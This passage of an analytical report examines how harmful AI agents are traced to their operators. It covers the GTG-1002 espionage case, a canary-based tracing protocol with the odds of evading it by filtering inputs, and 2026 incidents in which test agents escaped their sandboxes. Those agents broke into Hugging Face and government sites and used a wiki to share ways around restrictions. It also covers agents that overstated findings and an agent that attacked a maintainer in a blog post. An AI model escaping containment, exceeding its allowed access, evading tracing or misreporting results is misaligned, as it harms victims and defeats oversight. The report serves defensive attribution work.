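The guidelines exclude these outputs because Article 50(2) is meant to help people recognise synthetic content. Tracing attackers is a different purpose, and a provider can comply fully without leaving any mark on a break-in. The duty also applies to AI systems, so a developer that publishes only a model's parameters does not have to mark anything, although the Commission encourages it to.

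Article 50(1) may be more useful for attribution. It covers AI systems that interact directly with people, and the Commission's guidelines say that agents should disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. An agent that emails customers to stop them cancelling would have to say which company it represents, so customers it harassed would know whom to complain to. A fraudster will ignore the rule or lie. The rule also doesn't cover some careless operators, since an agent that only fetches web pages does not interact with anyone. If a price-monitoring agent overwhelmed a website, the site's owner would still not know whose agent it was. Proposals for signed agent requests are meant to close this gap.

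## Provider records: from an observed act to an account

Suppose an intruder's agent lists the files on a hacked server. The victim's log has the command, the time and an IP address that may belong to a stranger's home connection. The agent's framework then sends the list to a hosted model, which chooses the next command, and the model's provider logs the filenames under a customer's account. Matching the filenames could link the break-in to that account, but the victim doesn't know which provider to ask, and the provider can't tell that this list, among millions of others, came from a break-in.

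Investigators can link an observed act to an account in two ways. The provider can notice that an account behaves like an attacker's and then look for victims, or the victim can give providers something the agent read and ask whose records contain it.

### Starting from the account: GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known investigation that started from accounts. In mid-September 2025 the company detected suspicious use of Claude Code. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and labelled the group GTG-1002. The group had targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had breached a handful.

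Anthropic could read the operators' instructions, which a victim never sees. The operators claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Their framework split each attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and handed them to several copies of Claude. The records also showed how people and the model divided the work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing the attack, and a person spent two to ten minutes reading the result and approving the next step.

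Anthropic estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work on its own. It did not publish the calculation, and it is not obvious what unit it used to measure "tactical work". In a shorter post on the case, Anthropic estimated that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. It originally wrote in that post that the agent made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

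The records were less reliable about what happened on the victims' systems. Claude frequently overstated its findings, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. As with BOSSAI's logs, investigators have to check such claims against the victims' systems.

### The evidence for a state sponsor

Anthropic calls GTG-1002 a Chinese state-sponsored group without qualification in its full report, and makes the same judgement "with high confidence" in its shorter post. Neither document gives the evidence for state sponsorship. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, gave some of the reasons in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry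 of State Security. In the usage logs, the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently did nothing on a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

Working hours are a better clue here than in a victim's log, because a provider can see when a person typed an instruction or approved a step. But private contractors also keep office hours. The overlap with earlier groups would be stronger evidence if outsiders could examine it. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* describes the group more cautiously as a "likely China nexus espionage actor". Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* reports that China's foreign ministry accused Anthropic of making the allegation without evidence.

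Critics focused on what Anthropic had left out. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file signatures, which other defenders can look for in their own logs. The same complaint appears in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, and a consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* said the report also lacked any "attribution hint". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, welcomed the disclosure but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks the AI had actually sped up or how often people had to intervene. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with organisations that have information-sharing agreements with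 it.

Private sharing addresses the practical complaint better than the complaint about attribution. A company with the right agreement can search its logs for the attackers, but the accusation against China is public, and the public cannot check it. Publishing the indicators could have shown which earlier groups GTG-1002 resembled, but establishing that a state sponsored it would still require evidence of orders, money or employment.

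Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised a different doubt, about why Chinese state hackers, who have private models of their own, would choose an American service whose provider watches for misuse. Saade suggested that the group wanted publicity. Or the group may simply have chosen Claude Code because it was good at the job.

### How providers word their findings

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a threat report from June, distinguishes more carefully between levels of confidence. It covers two clusters of ChatGPT accounts used to write social media posts for covert campaigns. The operators were people using a chatbot, not AI agents, but OpenAI faced the same problem of tracing an account to an organisation. It judged that both clusters "likely originated in China", and that the operators of one were "likely" a team at a private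 technology company working for provincial governments. For the other, OpenAI wrote that it "could not establish the operators' precise institutional affiliation", although their prompts used the vocabulary of China's public security system.

OpenAI, like Saade, noticed that these operators had chosen American models over Chinese ones, and said it could not determine why. OpenAI also had its own interest in the case, because it linked the second cluster to accounts spreading false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data.

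The findings in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) vary in the same way. Unlike the GTG-1002 report, this report includes indicators of compromise for several of the groups.

| Cluster | Some of the published evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| "Data Center Bandwagon" (OpenAI) | Prompts in Simplified Chinese, an uploaded work report | Likely a private Chinese company with government clients |
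| "Tech and Tariffs" (OpenAI) | Prompts in Simplified Chinese, police vocabulary | Likely from China, institution unknown |
| GTG-20006 (Anthropic) | A Russian speaker's online handle, methods, Ukrainian and European targets | Consistent with public reports linking it to Midnight Blizzard, also known as APT29 |
| GTG-10007 (Anthropic) | Details of two operators' degree courses, one operator's internship and job interviews | Chinese-speaking operators, likely living in Changsha, two of them undergraduates |
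| GTG-54002 (Anthropic) | About 70 fake news sites that shared hosting and led to one account | A French advertising agency, customers unknown |

People tell a chatbot things they would never leave on a victim's server, so a provider can have very good evidence of who they are. It has weaker evidence of who is paying them. In the French case, Anthropic could name the agency but could not confirm which customers had commissioned the articles, and it found no evidence that a government was behind them. In the BOSSAI investigation, by contrast, the police found a customer first.

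A provider that starts from accounts will also miss many incidents. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse that it had identified through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Those methods look for activity that seems malicious to the provider. If an agent checked a shop's prices so often that the shop's website went down, its prompts would seem innocent, and only the shop would know about the outage.

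Sometimes an outsider can supply the information a provider needs to find an account. Anthropic found the account behind a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project that had independently identified the people involved. Most victims have only a log and cannot name the people responsible.

### Starting from the act: canaries

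Chocron and colleagues propose that the victim's side begin the search by placing distinctive content, called a canary, where the agent will read it. If the agent passes the canary to a hosted model, the canary ends up in the provider's records, and the provider can use it to look up the account.

The protocol has five parties: the agent, its operator, the provider, the victim and an authority. The authority is a police force, company or similar body that has registered with the provider and makes requests on victims' behalf. Victims cannot make requests themselves, which limits both the provider's workload and the scope for abuse. The search has four steps:

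1. The authority puts a canary into something the agent will read and notes the time.
2. It asks the participating providers to check whether they host the agent's model.
3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active around that time.
4. A provider that finds a match either deals with the operator itself, for example by sending a warning, or gives the authority the account details if the law allows.

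If the agent answers messages, the authority can write to it. Otherwise the authority has to predict where the agent will go next. This is easy when the agent keeps harassing the same person, harder when it is working through a company's staff list, and harder still when the only pattern is the kind of organisation it attacks. A planted file can raise an alert when the agent opens it, which tells the authority the time of access.

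If the operator does not resist, a random string is enough, and the provider searches for an exact match. In tests on simulated conversations, this search found nearly every planted string and almost never flagged an unmarked conversation. Chocron and colleagues also let the authority use text the agent has already read, if it is long enough to be unique among the sessions searched. A victim who discovers a break-in a day later could therefore submit some of the files the intruder opened, if the logs still exist.

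An exact match shows which account's session contained the text, but that account may not be the attacker's. The victim's security staff might paste the same file into a chatbot while investigating, so the provider should check what each matching session was used for.

### Operators who filter what the agent reads

An operator who knows about canaries can use software to rewrite incoming text before it reaches the model. When a second model paraphrased the simulated conversations, the exact search found only about 20 per cent of the strings. Chocron and colleagues respond by hiding the canary in something the agent needs. For example, an intruder's agent navigates a network by reading filenames, so a filter that removed every distinctive filename would leave the agent unable to navigate.

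They tested this on 15 hacking challenges, small websites with a hidden code for the agent to find. The agent ran on Qwen 3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. Without a filter, it succeeded in 51 per cent of its attempts. With a filter told to look for canaries, it succeeded in 9 per cent. Even with this filter, the model still received 77 per cent of the canaries in filenames and 70 per cent of those in visible identifiers.

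When exact text will not survive, the authority can use a meaning-based canary, which is a property of the content rather than a particular string. In a conversation with a scam agent, it might be a topic the supposed victim keeps returning to. On a website, it might be the kind of site the page appears to be, such as a charity or a sports club. A classifier then estimates which properties each session contains. The filter cannot easily remove these properties, because a scam agent has to respond to its target's concerns to be effective, and removing the signs that a page belongs to a charity would also remove much of the information the agent was looking for.

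Some properties are much easier to recognise than others after a page has been rewritten. When a filter rewrote the hacking challenges' pages, the classifier could still recognise the charity pages almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on those made to look like a school's or university's. The charity result is based on only 18 planted examples.

### The matching rule

A single property, such as an angry tone, would match far too many innocent sessions, so the authority secretly picks k properties at random from a list of n suitable ones and plants them. The provider reports any session that contains at least m of the k.

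The secret draw gives the authority an advantage over an operator who knows the whole list. In the hacking tests, the list had 28 properties, the authority planted seven, and the provider needed to find five of those seven for a match. An operator could have avoided every match by discarding any page that showed five or more of the 28, but would also have discarded 63 per cent of ordinary pages. The provider checked only for the seven it had been given and wrongly matched 3.8 per cent of ordinary pages.

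Alternatively, the operator could try to remove s of the listed properties from everything the agent reads, without knowing which ones the authority drew. To prevent a match, the filter has to remove at least k − m + 1 of the planted ones. Chocron and colleagues give the probability of that:

P(no match) = sum of C(s, i) × C(n − s, k − i) ÷ C(n, k), for i from k − m + 1 to k

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a list of 28 with seven planted, the formula gives these results:

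| Properties removed, out of 28 | Chance of escaping if five matches are needed | Chance of escaping if three are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 22% | 0.4% |
| 14 | 81% | 19% |
| 24 | 100% | 96% |

Lowering the threshold makes escape much harder but also causes the provider to match more innocent sessions. The formula assumes that the operator picks the properties in advance and that the filter removes them completely, so it does not cover a filter that adapts to each page.

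### Detection and false matches

The table gives the results for meaning-based canaries. The figures for conversations and web pages come from the paper's May 2026 first version, and those for the hacking challenges come from a later revision.

| Setting | Matches needed, out of those planted | Found when the operator did not filter | Found when the operator filtered | Unrelated sessions wrongly matched |
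|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 7 of 20 | about 100% | over 97% | about 1% |
| Web pages | 3 of 5 | about 100% | 82% | none of about 7,000 |
| Hacking challenges | 5 of 7 | 100% | 97%, or 84% if the filter had the list | 3.8% |

The filter in the conversation test only paraphrased. In the revision, Chocron and colleagues also gave the filter the list of properties and told it to change each one it found into another. With nine properties planted, the provider found 92 per cent of conversations when it required two matches, but only 47 per cent when it required four.

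As with fingerprints, a low error rate can still produce mostly false matches when there are many sessions to compare, and Chocron and colleagues expect a provider to have millions in progress at once. Among one million sessions, a 1 per cent error rate would produce 10,000 false matches alongside the right one, and a 3.8 per cent rate would produce 38,000. The web result had no errors in 7,000 pages, but the true error rate could still be about 0.04 per cent, which would produce about 400 false matches in a million sessions.

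The provider would rank the matches by score and review the best, and an agent whose operator does not filter should come near the top. The provider could also repeat the exercise to help rule out chance matches. If errors were independent, an account that matches by chance once in 100 times would match three times in a row only once in a million. The real odds are probably higher, because accounts that send a lot of text will keep matching by accident. An operator who works for three weeks may also not be active long enough for the authority to try three times.

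The evidence that evasion spoils the agent's work is also weaker than Chocron and colleagues suggest. The fall from 51 to 9 per cent came from removing identifiers. In the tests of meaning-based canaries, the agent solved 46 per cent of the challenges with no canaries and no filter. With canaries but still no filter, it solved between 21 and 50 per cent at two settings. The researchers acknowledge this noise in their revision, and it is large enough to hide much of the filter's effect. Both the agent and the filter ran on a small model, and a better filter might do less damage. The researchers also disclose that they chose the classifier's sensitivity for the hacking challenges after seeing the results.

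Searching for exact strings takes little compute. In a benchmark on 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions, and searching the stored tokens took about half as long as searching the text. Search time therefore depends on how many sessions the provider ran around the time of the canary, not on how many older logs it keeps. The benchmark did not include meaning-based search, for which a provider would have to run a classifier on every session in the window or store some of the model's internal data for a classifier to use.

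### Missing logs and unreachable models

Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider is honest, searches when asked and does not warn the operator. That is plausible for a large company with a reputation to protect, but the authority needs cooperation from whichever provider the operator chose. A scheme limited to American providers would miss ARTEX attacks that ran on Chinese services.

They also assume that the provider has a log to search, without specifying how long it should keep one. Some providers sell businesses zero-retention contracts, under which they do not store prompts or answers after returning a result. The provider would then know only that the account was one of many thousands active at the right time, not what any of them had read. It could still check prompts for a canary as they arrived, if the authority had registered the canary beforehand and the contract allowed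 the check. That would work for a decoy file planted in advance, but not for a victim who found the break-in the next morning.

The agent must also read the canary and pass it on. Many web agents strip a page down before the model sees it, and this often removed canaries hidden in the page's code, while those in the visible text mostly survived. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully test canaries placed for an agent whose next move is uncertain. Investigators may usually face that uncertainty when operators are short-lived.

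None of this works if the operator runs the model themselves. Chocron and colleagues reply that even capable attackers accept the risk of using a hosted model because the best models are available only as hosted services, and they cite GTG-1002 as an example. But GTG-1002 is publicly known because Anthropic could see it. Attackers who run their own models never appear in a provider's threat reports, so those reports cannot show how common such attackers are.

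### Stolen keys and several providers

The account that a search finds may belong to another victim, as in some ARTEX attacks. A French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

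If a key was stolen, an authority that treated the account holder as the operator could raid the wrong company. The search would still be useful, since the owner could cancel the key and the provider would have the intruder's prompts. Working only from stolen keys, Anthropic could tell that GTG-50029 was one French speaker with 42 targets. Customer verification would not help in such cases, because the verified customer is the victim.

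Attacks that use several providers, like the one on Mexican government bodies, complicate the search further. A Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, got into an AI company's testing system and took its keys for more than one provider. If an agent divides its work among models, the planted properties may be split so that no single provider finds enough of them for a match. Chocron and colleagues leave open how to combine results from several accounts or sessions to identify one campaign.

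### The privacy cost of a search

Every search covers the prompts of everyone using the service at the time, nearly all of whom will have had nothing to do with the incident. If the search is for an exact random string, software can discard the unrelated sessions without anyone reading them. A meaning-based search is more intrusive because staff would have to review the false matches. The page types in the revised tests include religious, medical and gambling sites, so a reviewer could learn that an innocent customer had been reading about an illness.

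The authority could also misuse an exact search. The protocol lets it submit text that the agent has already read, and a provider cannot easily tell whether a passage came from a hacked server or from a leaked government memo. A police force could use such a request to find the journalist who asked a chatbot to summarise the memo. Chocron and colleagues rely on registration and an audit trail. These would record the abuse and give the provider grounds to refuse unauthorised requests, but they would not stop a registered authority from lying.

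A provider could protect its users better by searching only for random strings that it had issued itself. But victims could no longer submit text from a past break-in, and operators who filter would be much harder to find. That tradeoff might be acceptable for many incidents, especially if the provider warned the operator and did not disclose the account holder's name.

### One case or thousands

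In the first version of their paper, Chocron and colleagues argued that all existing ways of finding an operator fail. For example, a provider cannot search its logs for "some agent" that caused harm, and police can compel disclosure only if they know which provider to ask and roughly which session to ask about. The revision drops the claim that they all fail and instead bases the argument for canaries on the number of cases.

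Anthropic's investigators traced GTG-1002 at least as far as the accounts, but it took them ten days with extensive help from Claude. Few companies would put that much work into tracing an agent that sends abusive emails to one person or overloads a small shop's website.

Canaries would make the search less work, though someone would still have to review the matches and decide whom to tell. The protocol is most plausible for careless operators, who do not filter what their agents read. A random string would identify the account with almost no risk of a false match, and the provider could warn the customer the same day without identifying them to the victim or the police.

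## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026 and how the operator was found

In several 2026 incidents, the operator was a model provider, OpenAI, and not one of its customers. OpenAI was running agents on its own models to train and test them, and some of these agents broke into other organisations' systems or used other people's websites as message boards without being asked to. OpenAI had meant to give them little or no internet access, but they found unintended ways out through the few services they could reach. Outsiders could see what the agents did but not who was running them. OpenAI later confirmed some of the cases, which can now be used to check which clues were reliable.

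### Hugging Face, 11 to 21 July

Public attribution of the Hugging Face intrusion came ten days after the break-in. The dates come from Hugging Face's disclosure and the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | Agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI reach the internet and collect Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed |
| 11 to 13 | The agents break into part of Hugging Face's production systems |
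| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model the agents used |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected |
| 19 | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity in its research systems |
| 20 | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly |

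By 16 July, Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company first tried to analyse them with hosted AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the attack commands in the log, so it ran an open-weight model on its own computers. It used the log to reconstruct the timeline and list the stolen credentials. It concluded that an autonomous agent framework, apparently built on a security-research tool, had run the whole attack from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The command traffic kept moving between public services.

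None of this led to OpenAI, and its report explains why. The agents logged in with strangers' credentials. They stored files in an account that belonged to a customer of another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and relayed some of their traffic through someone else's application on a cloud service. They passed commands to the hijacked machines through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. An investigator who followed any of these traces would have arrived at somebody who had nothing to do with the attack. A careful attacker would do the same to hide, but these agents may just have been using whatever they could reach, since OpenAI describes the episode as a by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

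Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never released, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face had incorrectly suggested that the activity came from either a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight model without safeguards. Nobody outside OpenAI had samples of the research model, so fingerprinting could not have identified it. A canary search limited to customers' sessions would also have failed, because the agents were not using a customer account.

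The private files the agents took might have been a better clue. They included archives from CyberGym, a set of hacking exercises for testing AI models. Few intruders have any use for the answers, except a model being tested on the exercises. A rival developer might also want them, but the list of suspects would still have been short. In the Diamond Model, this is a direct link between victim and adversary.

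### How the two companies made the link

The alert on 19 July came from other test runs, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and had no direct connection to Hugging Face. OpenAI had seen similar signs before. On 27 June its responders traced a burst of network scanning to the same kind of hacking test and let the test continue. On 5 July they found that an intruder had taken over Artifactory, the server that supplied software packages to the test environments. Yet when Hugging Face described an attack by a swarm of agents, OpenAI got in touch only as a possible victim. If the later agents had been harder to detect, the link might have taken much longer to find.

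Once OpenAI was investigating its own agents, it took about a day to link them to the Hugging Face break-in. Its security team used a file the agents had left on Organization 1's platform to find the account they had used for storage. The team found Hugging Face credentials among the files there and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face also said its own evidence contained the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (the network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

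The matching credentials and account are weaker evidence than they look, because someone else could have produced both matches. The agents had collected some Hugging Face credentials from public pages, and it is unclear whether the two that matched were among them. The password to the Organization 1 account had also leaked, and some of the files in it were public. A stranger who found the account could have picked up the credentials there, so the credential match and the account match are best counted as one clue.

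The hostname is harder to explain away, because a stranger attacking Hugging Face would have had little reason to use the package server in OpenAI's test environment unless they had also broken into OpenAI. Such a break-in was a real possibility on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders were cleaning up a compromised server, and it would have made OpenAI a second victim. OpenAI could rule it out because it had records of the test runs and used them to reconstruct the attack step by step, which Hugging Face could not have done from its side.

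No outsider has publicly checked this part of the account. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the agents' behaviour with the research group Redwood Research, but the review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process. CrowdStrike validated key findings while working for OpenAI's lawyers. Still, a company has little reason to falsely claim responsibility for a break-in, and Hugging Face holds half of the evidence.

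### The German wiki

People with no access to anyone's private records found the next case. According to TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the web in late August for signs of unauthorised agents when they found DSEwiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, then about 17,000 in roughly six weeks starting on 24 May 2026.

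In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (collusion.wiki, 4 September), Von Arx, Byrd and two co-authors reconstructed the events from the wiki's edit history. The agents were answering timed questions that required looking things up online. They used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions, and when an administrator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup with a name starting "ZZZ".

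The researchers could not see the agents' reasoning or the accounts behind them. They had four main clues to the operator.

| Clue | Who else could have produced it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| About half the accounts had names that alluded to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" | Anyone, on purpose or by mistake | Weak |
| 98.5 per cent of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses | Any Azure customer | Weak |
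| OpenAI's web-fetching service produced related traffic | Any ChatGPT user | Weak |
| People on OpenAI's own network visited the wiki the day before the edits stopped | Hardly anyone | Strong |

The names could be false even if nobody meant to deceive. Other developers' models sometimes claim to be OpenAI's, as the LLMmap tests found, and such an agent might well call itself "OpenAIResearcher". The agents used more than 3,700 names, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), but that number does not help identify the operator if one mistaken model, or one prankster with an agent, could have produced them all.

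The Azure figure has the same problem. If a fifth of all agents on rented cloud servers run on Azure, finding a swarm there would be at most five times as likely if OpenAI was running it as if someone else was. The 17,000 edits count as a single clue, because agents working for one operator tend to run in one place. Some of the remaining edits came through other cloud companies or Tor, an anonymity network, so the agents could also change their addresses.

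eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that the researchers found traffic from ChatGPT-User, the program that opens web pages on behalf of people using ChatGPT. Any software can identify itself as ChatGPT-User, but OpenAI publishes the network addresses of its fetchers, so a site owner can check whether a request came from OpenAI. Even a genuine fetch only shows that the request passed through OpenAI. According to the company's documentation, its users start these visits, so anyone could be behind one.

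The visits from OpenAI's network are much better evidence, because an outsider could hardly fake them. On 21 June, addresses on that network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki the way a person would. The agents had edited the wiki on 26 of the previous 30 days, and on 22 June they abruptly stopped. Thirty-three OpenAI-related addresses visited on 26 June, which looks like a team investigating.

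The timing of the visits counts against innocent explanations, such as an employee hearing about a wiki full of pages mentioning OpenAI and taking a look. If the agents were going to stop for an unrelated reason within a month of the first visit anyway, the chance of their stopping the next day would be about one in 30. The administrator's deletions probably didn't stop the agents, because they had been working around those, and a few edits on 1 and 2 July show that the wiki was still open to them.

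This clue existed only because DSEwiki publishes its visitors' addresses, which few websites do. If the agents had picked a wiki that doesn't, the researchers would have had only the three weak clues, which depend on the operator's honesty, the choice of cloud company and who happened to be using ChatGPT.

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes the attribution to OpenAI as an educated guess, which turned out to be right. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, notes that Reuters' report on the wiki also quoted unnamed OpenAI employees who had known about it for weeks. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, a day after the Reuters report, but did not say when it had found out. Judging by the visits on 21 June, OpenAI seems to have known about 11 weeks before the public did. It had also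 sent the European Commission an incident report about the wiki, on a date that the Commission would not disclose.

Von Arx and her co-authors think the wiki agents were probably a different swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI operated both swarms, and both built message boards. An analyst matching techniques might therefore correctly infer a single operator but also, probably wrongly, a single swarm. The message boards alone would not have shown that the operator was OpenAI.

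### Searching for more sites

Within hours of the wiki data being published, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had given the data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that his group of volunteers found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of the finds consisted of a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not trace most of the sites to any company.

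Reuters, in an article carried by The Express Tribune (2026), attributed activity on more than ten further sites to OpenAI's agents, based on six independent investigations. One of the investigators, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, counted 18 sites. The two accounts may describe many of the same posts with different degrees of caution.

Matching phrases are reasonable evidence for posts from before 4 September, when hardly anyone knew the phrases, but poor evidence for later posts, because any person or agent that had read the published data could have copied the phrases.

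A credential can mislead in the same way as a phrase. Fortune (2026) describes how agents requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, which wrote their queries for FBI crime data into a public log. The log also contained a user's access key. One researcher told Fortune that almost anyone could get such keys and that some people guarded theirs poorly, so the key's owner may have had no connection with the agents.

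### Government websites

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, looked for agents in the records of two public web services. Arquivo.pt is a Portuguese web archive that saves a copy of a page on request, and urlquery.net opens suspicious URLs and shows what is there. An agent that cannot open a page itself can ask one of these services to do it. The website then receives only the service's address, but the service keeps a public record of the request.

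In these records, Cable, Chiu and colleagues found more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June, including one crude and unsuccessful hacking attempt (*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, 2026). The queries combined the 2017–18 school year, the number of pupils reporting racial harassment or bullying, and four southern states. The same details appear in one question in DeepSearchQA, a set of web-research questions that Google published for testing AI models.

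The year, the subject and all four states are very unlikely to match by chance, so the match is excellent evidence of what the agents were doing. It does little to identify who was running them, because anyone can download the questions and run any model on them.

More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag that began with "oai", and nearly all of these matched the same question. In the example that Cable and colleagues published, the digits after the letters give a time, in seconds since the start of 1970, about 16 seconds before the archive recorded the request. Programmers often add a changing number to a web address to get a fresh copy of a page rather than a stored one. The letters aren't needed for that, so the agent, or whoever wrote its software, probably chose them as a label.

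A label that nobody was likely to read is a somewhat better clue than a username on a public wiki, because it is less likely to be meant to deceive. But anyone can type "oai", and a model could choose it by mistake. Library software also uses "oai" for the Open Archives Initiative, a standard for sharing catalogue records. That meaning would be odd in a query about bullying, but it is another reason not to rely on the tag alone.

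### Where Transluce would not name OpenAI

Cable and colleagues also found 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, on 28 May and 9 June, from agents apparently looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the requests contained attempts to attack the site. The agents used Arquivo.pt, searched for obscure facts and probed for security holes. OpenAI's agents were doing the same things in the same weeks, but Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI.

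They made a similar distinction in their work on urlquery.net, where they found attempts to hack three sources of public data. They linked the attempts on Data USA, a statistics site, and on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare to the agents from the German wiki, because the targets, tactics and timing matched. They did not link those agents to the attempts on the University of New Mexico's digital library, which agents attacked on 25 and 26 May, just after the wiki agents had become active.

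The coverage dropped that caution. The headline and summary of Nolan (2026), *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, grouped all three targets under OpenAI's name. Anyone who then looked for incidents similar to the one in New Mexico would be comparing them with a case that nobody had firmly attributed.

Later findings suggest that Transluce was right to hold back. Its running list, *Incident Investigations*, includes an October case in which models from the companies behind MiniMax, GLM and Grok tried to get past website restrictions while answering public test questions. Agents from at least four developers may therefore behave this way, so the behaviour is weaker evidence against any one of them. Transluce marked two other October cases "model and operator unknown", although the agents in one had used urlquery.net.

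### What OpenAI and others confirmed

The Australian attribution gained support almost immediately. On 23 September, the day Cable and colleagues published their urlquery.net findings, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI agents had got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues think the intrusions he announced probably overlap with the incident they found.

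The damage was worse than the public records had shown. Cable and colleagues saw only a few failed attempts, but *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reported Australia's disclosure that an agent had reached non-public government information. Working for the firm Asymmetric Security, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues then spent 48 hours examining publicly available data. Their report, *Rogue Agents Investigation* (2026), found that agents had got into staging environments, where developers test changes to a website. It warned that some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible, so outsiders could not rule out access to sensitive data. Outsiders can sometimes identify the operator from public traces, but they need the victim's or the operator's records to find out what the agents took.

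The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published its own findings on 5 October. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the foundation found unapproved edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and heavy traffic that "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. The foundation said only that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents. It had focused its search on OpenAI's agents from the start, which made it less likely to notice if the evidence also fit another operator. It published a list of the edits, so others can test that part of its conclusion.

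Attribution was simpler for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, because it had run the agents itself. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor on 28 July and found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI identified and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, so an outsider who recognised either model would still have needed the provider's records to learn that AISI was the operator.

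## Identifying agents and customers in advance

AISI could attribute its own incident quickly because it already knew who had started the agents. Several proposals would give other victims some of that advantage by recording who is responsible for an agent, or for a customer account, before anything goes wrong.

An incident from February 2026 shows why people want agents identified in advance. A GitHub account called "crabby-rathbun" offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a popular free library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the code because the project requires contributions to come from people, according to reports collected by the AI Incident Database. The agent behind the account, which went by MJ Rathbun, responded with a blog post accusing Shambaugh of "gatekeeping". The agent had searched his earlier work for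 signs of hypocrisy, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.

Anyone could see the account, the code and the blog. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) inferred that the agent was probably running on the agent framework OpenClaw, partly because its profile was full of the crustacean emoji that OpenClaw's users like. None of this identified the operator. In mid-February the operator came forward anonymously. The Decoder reports that he apologised, called the project a "social experiment" and said he had not ordered the post or read it before it appeared.

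Outsiders cannot check that account, or even be certain that an agent wrote the post on its own. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to an "alleged AI agent" and points out that people had been posing as agents on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents. The public knows a good deal about the agent but has only an unnamed person's word for the rest.

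### What an identifier would contain

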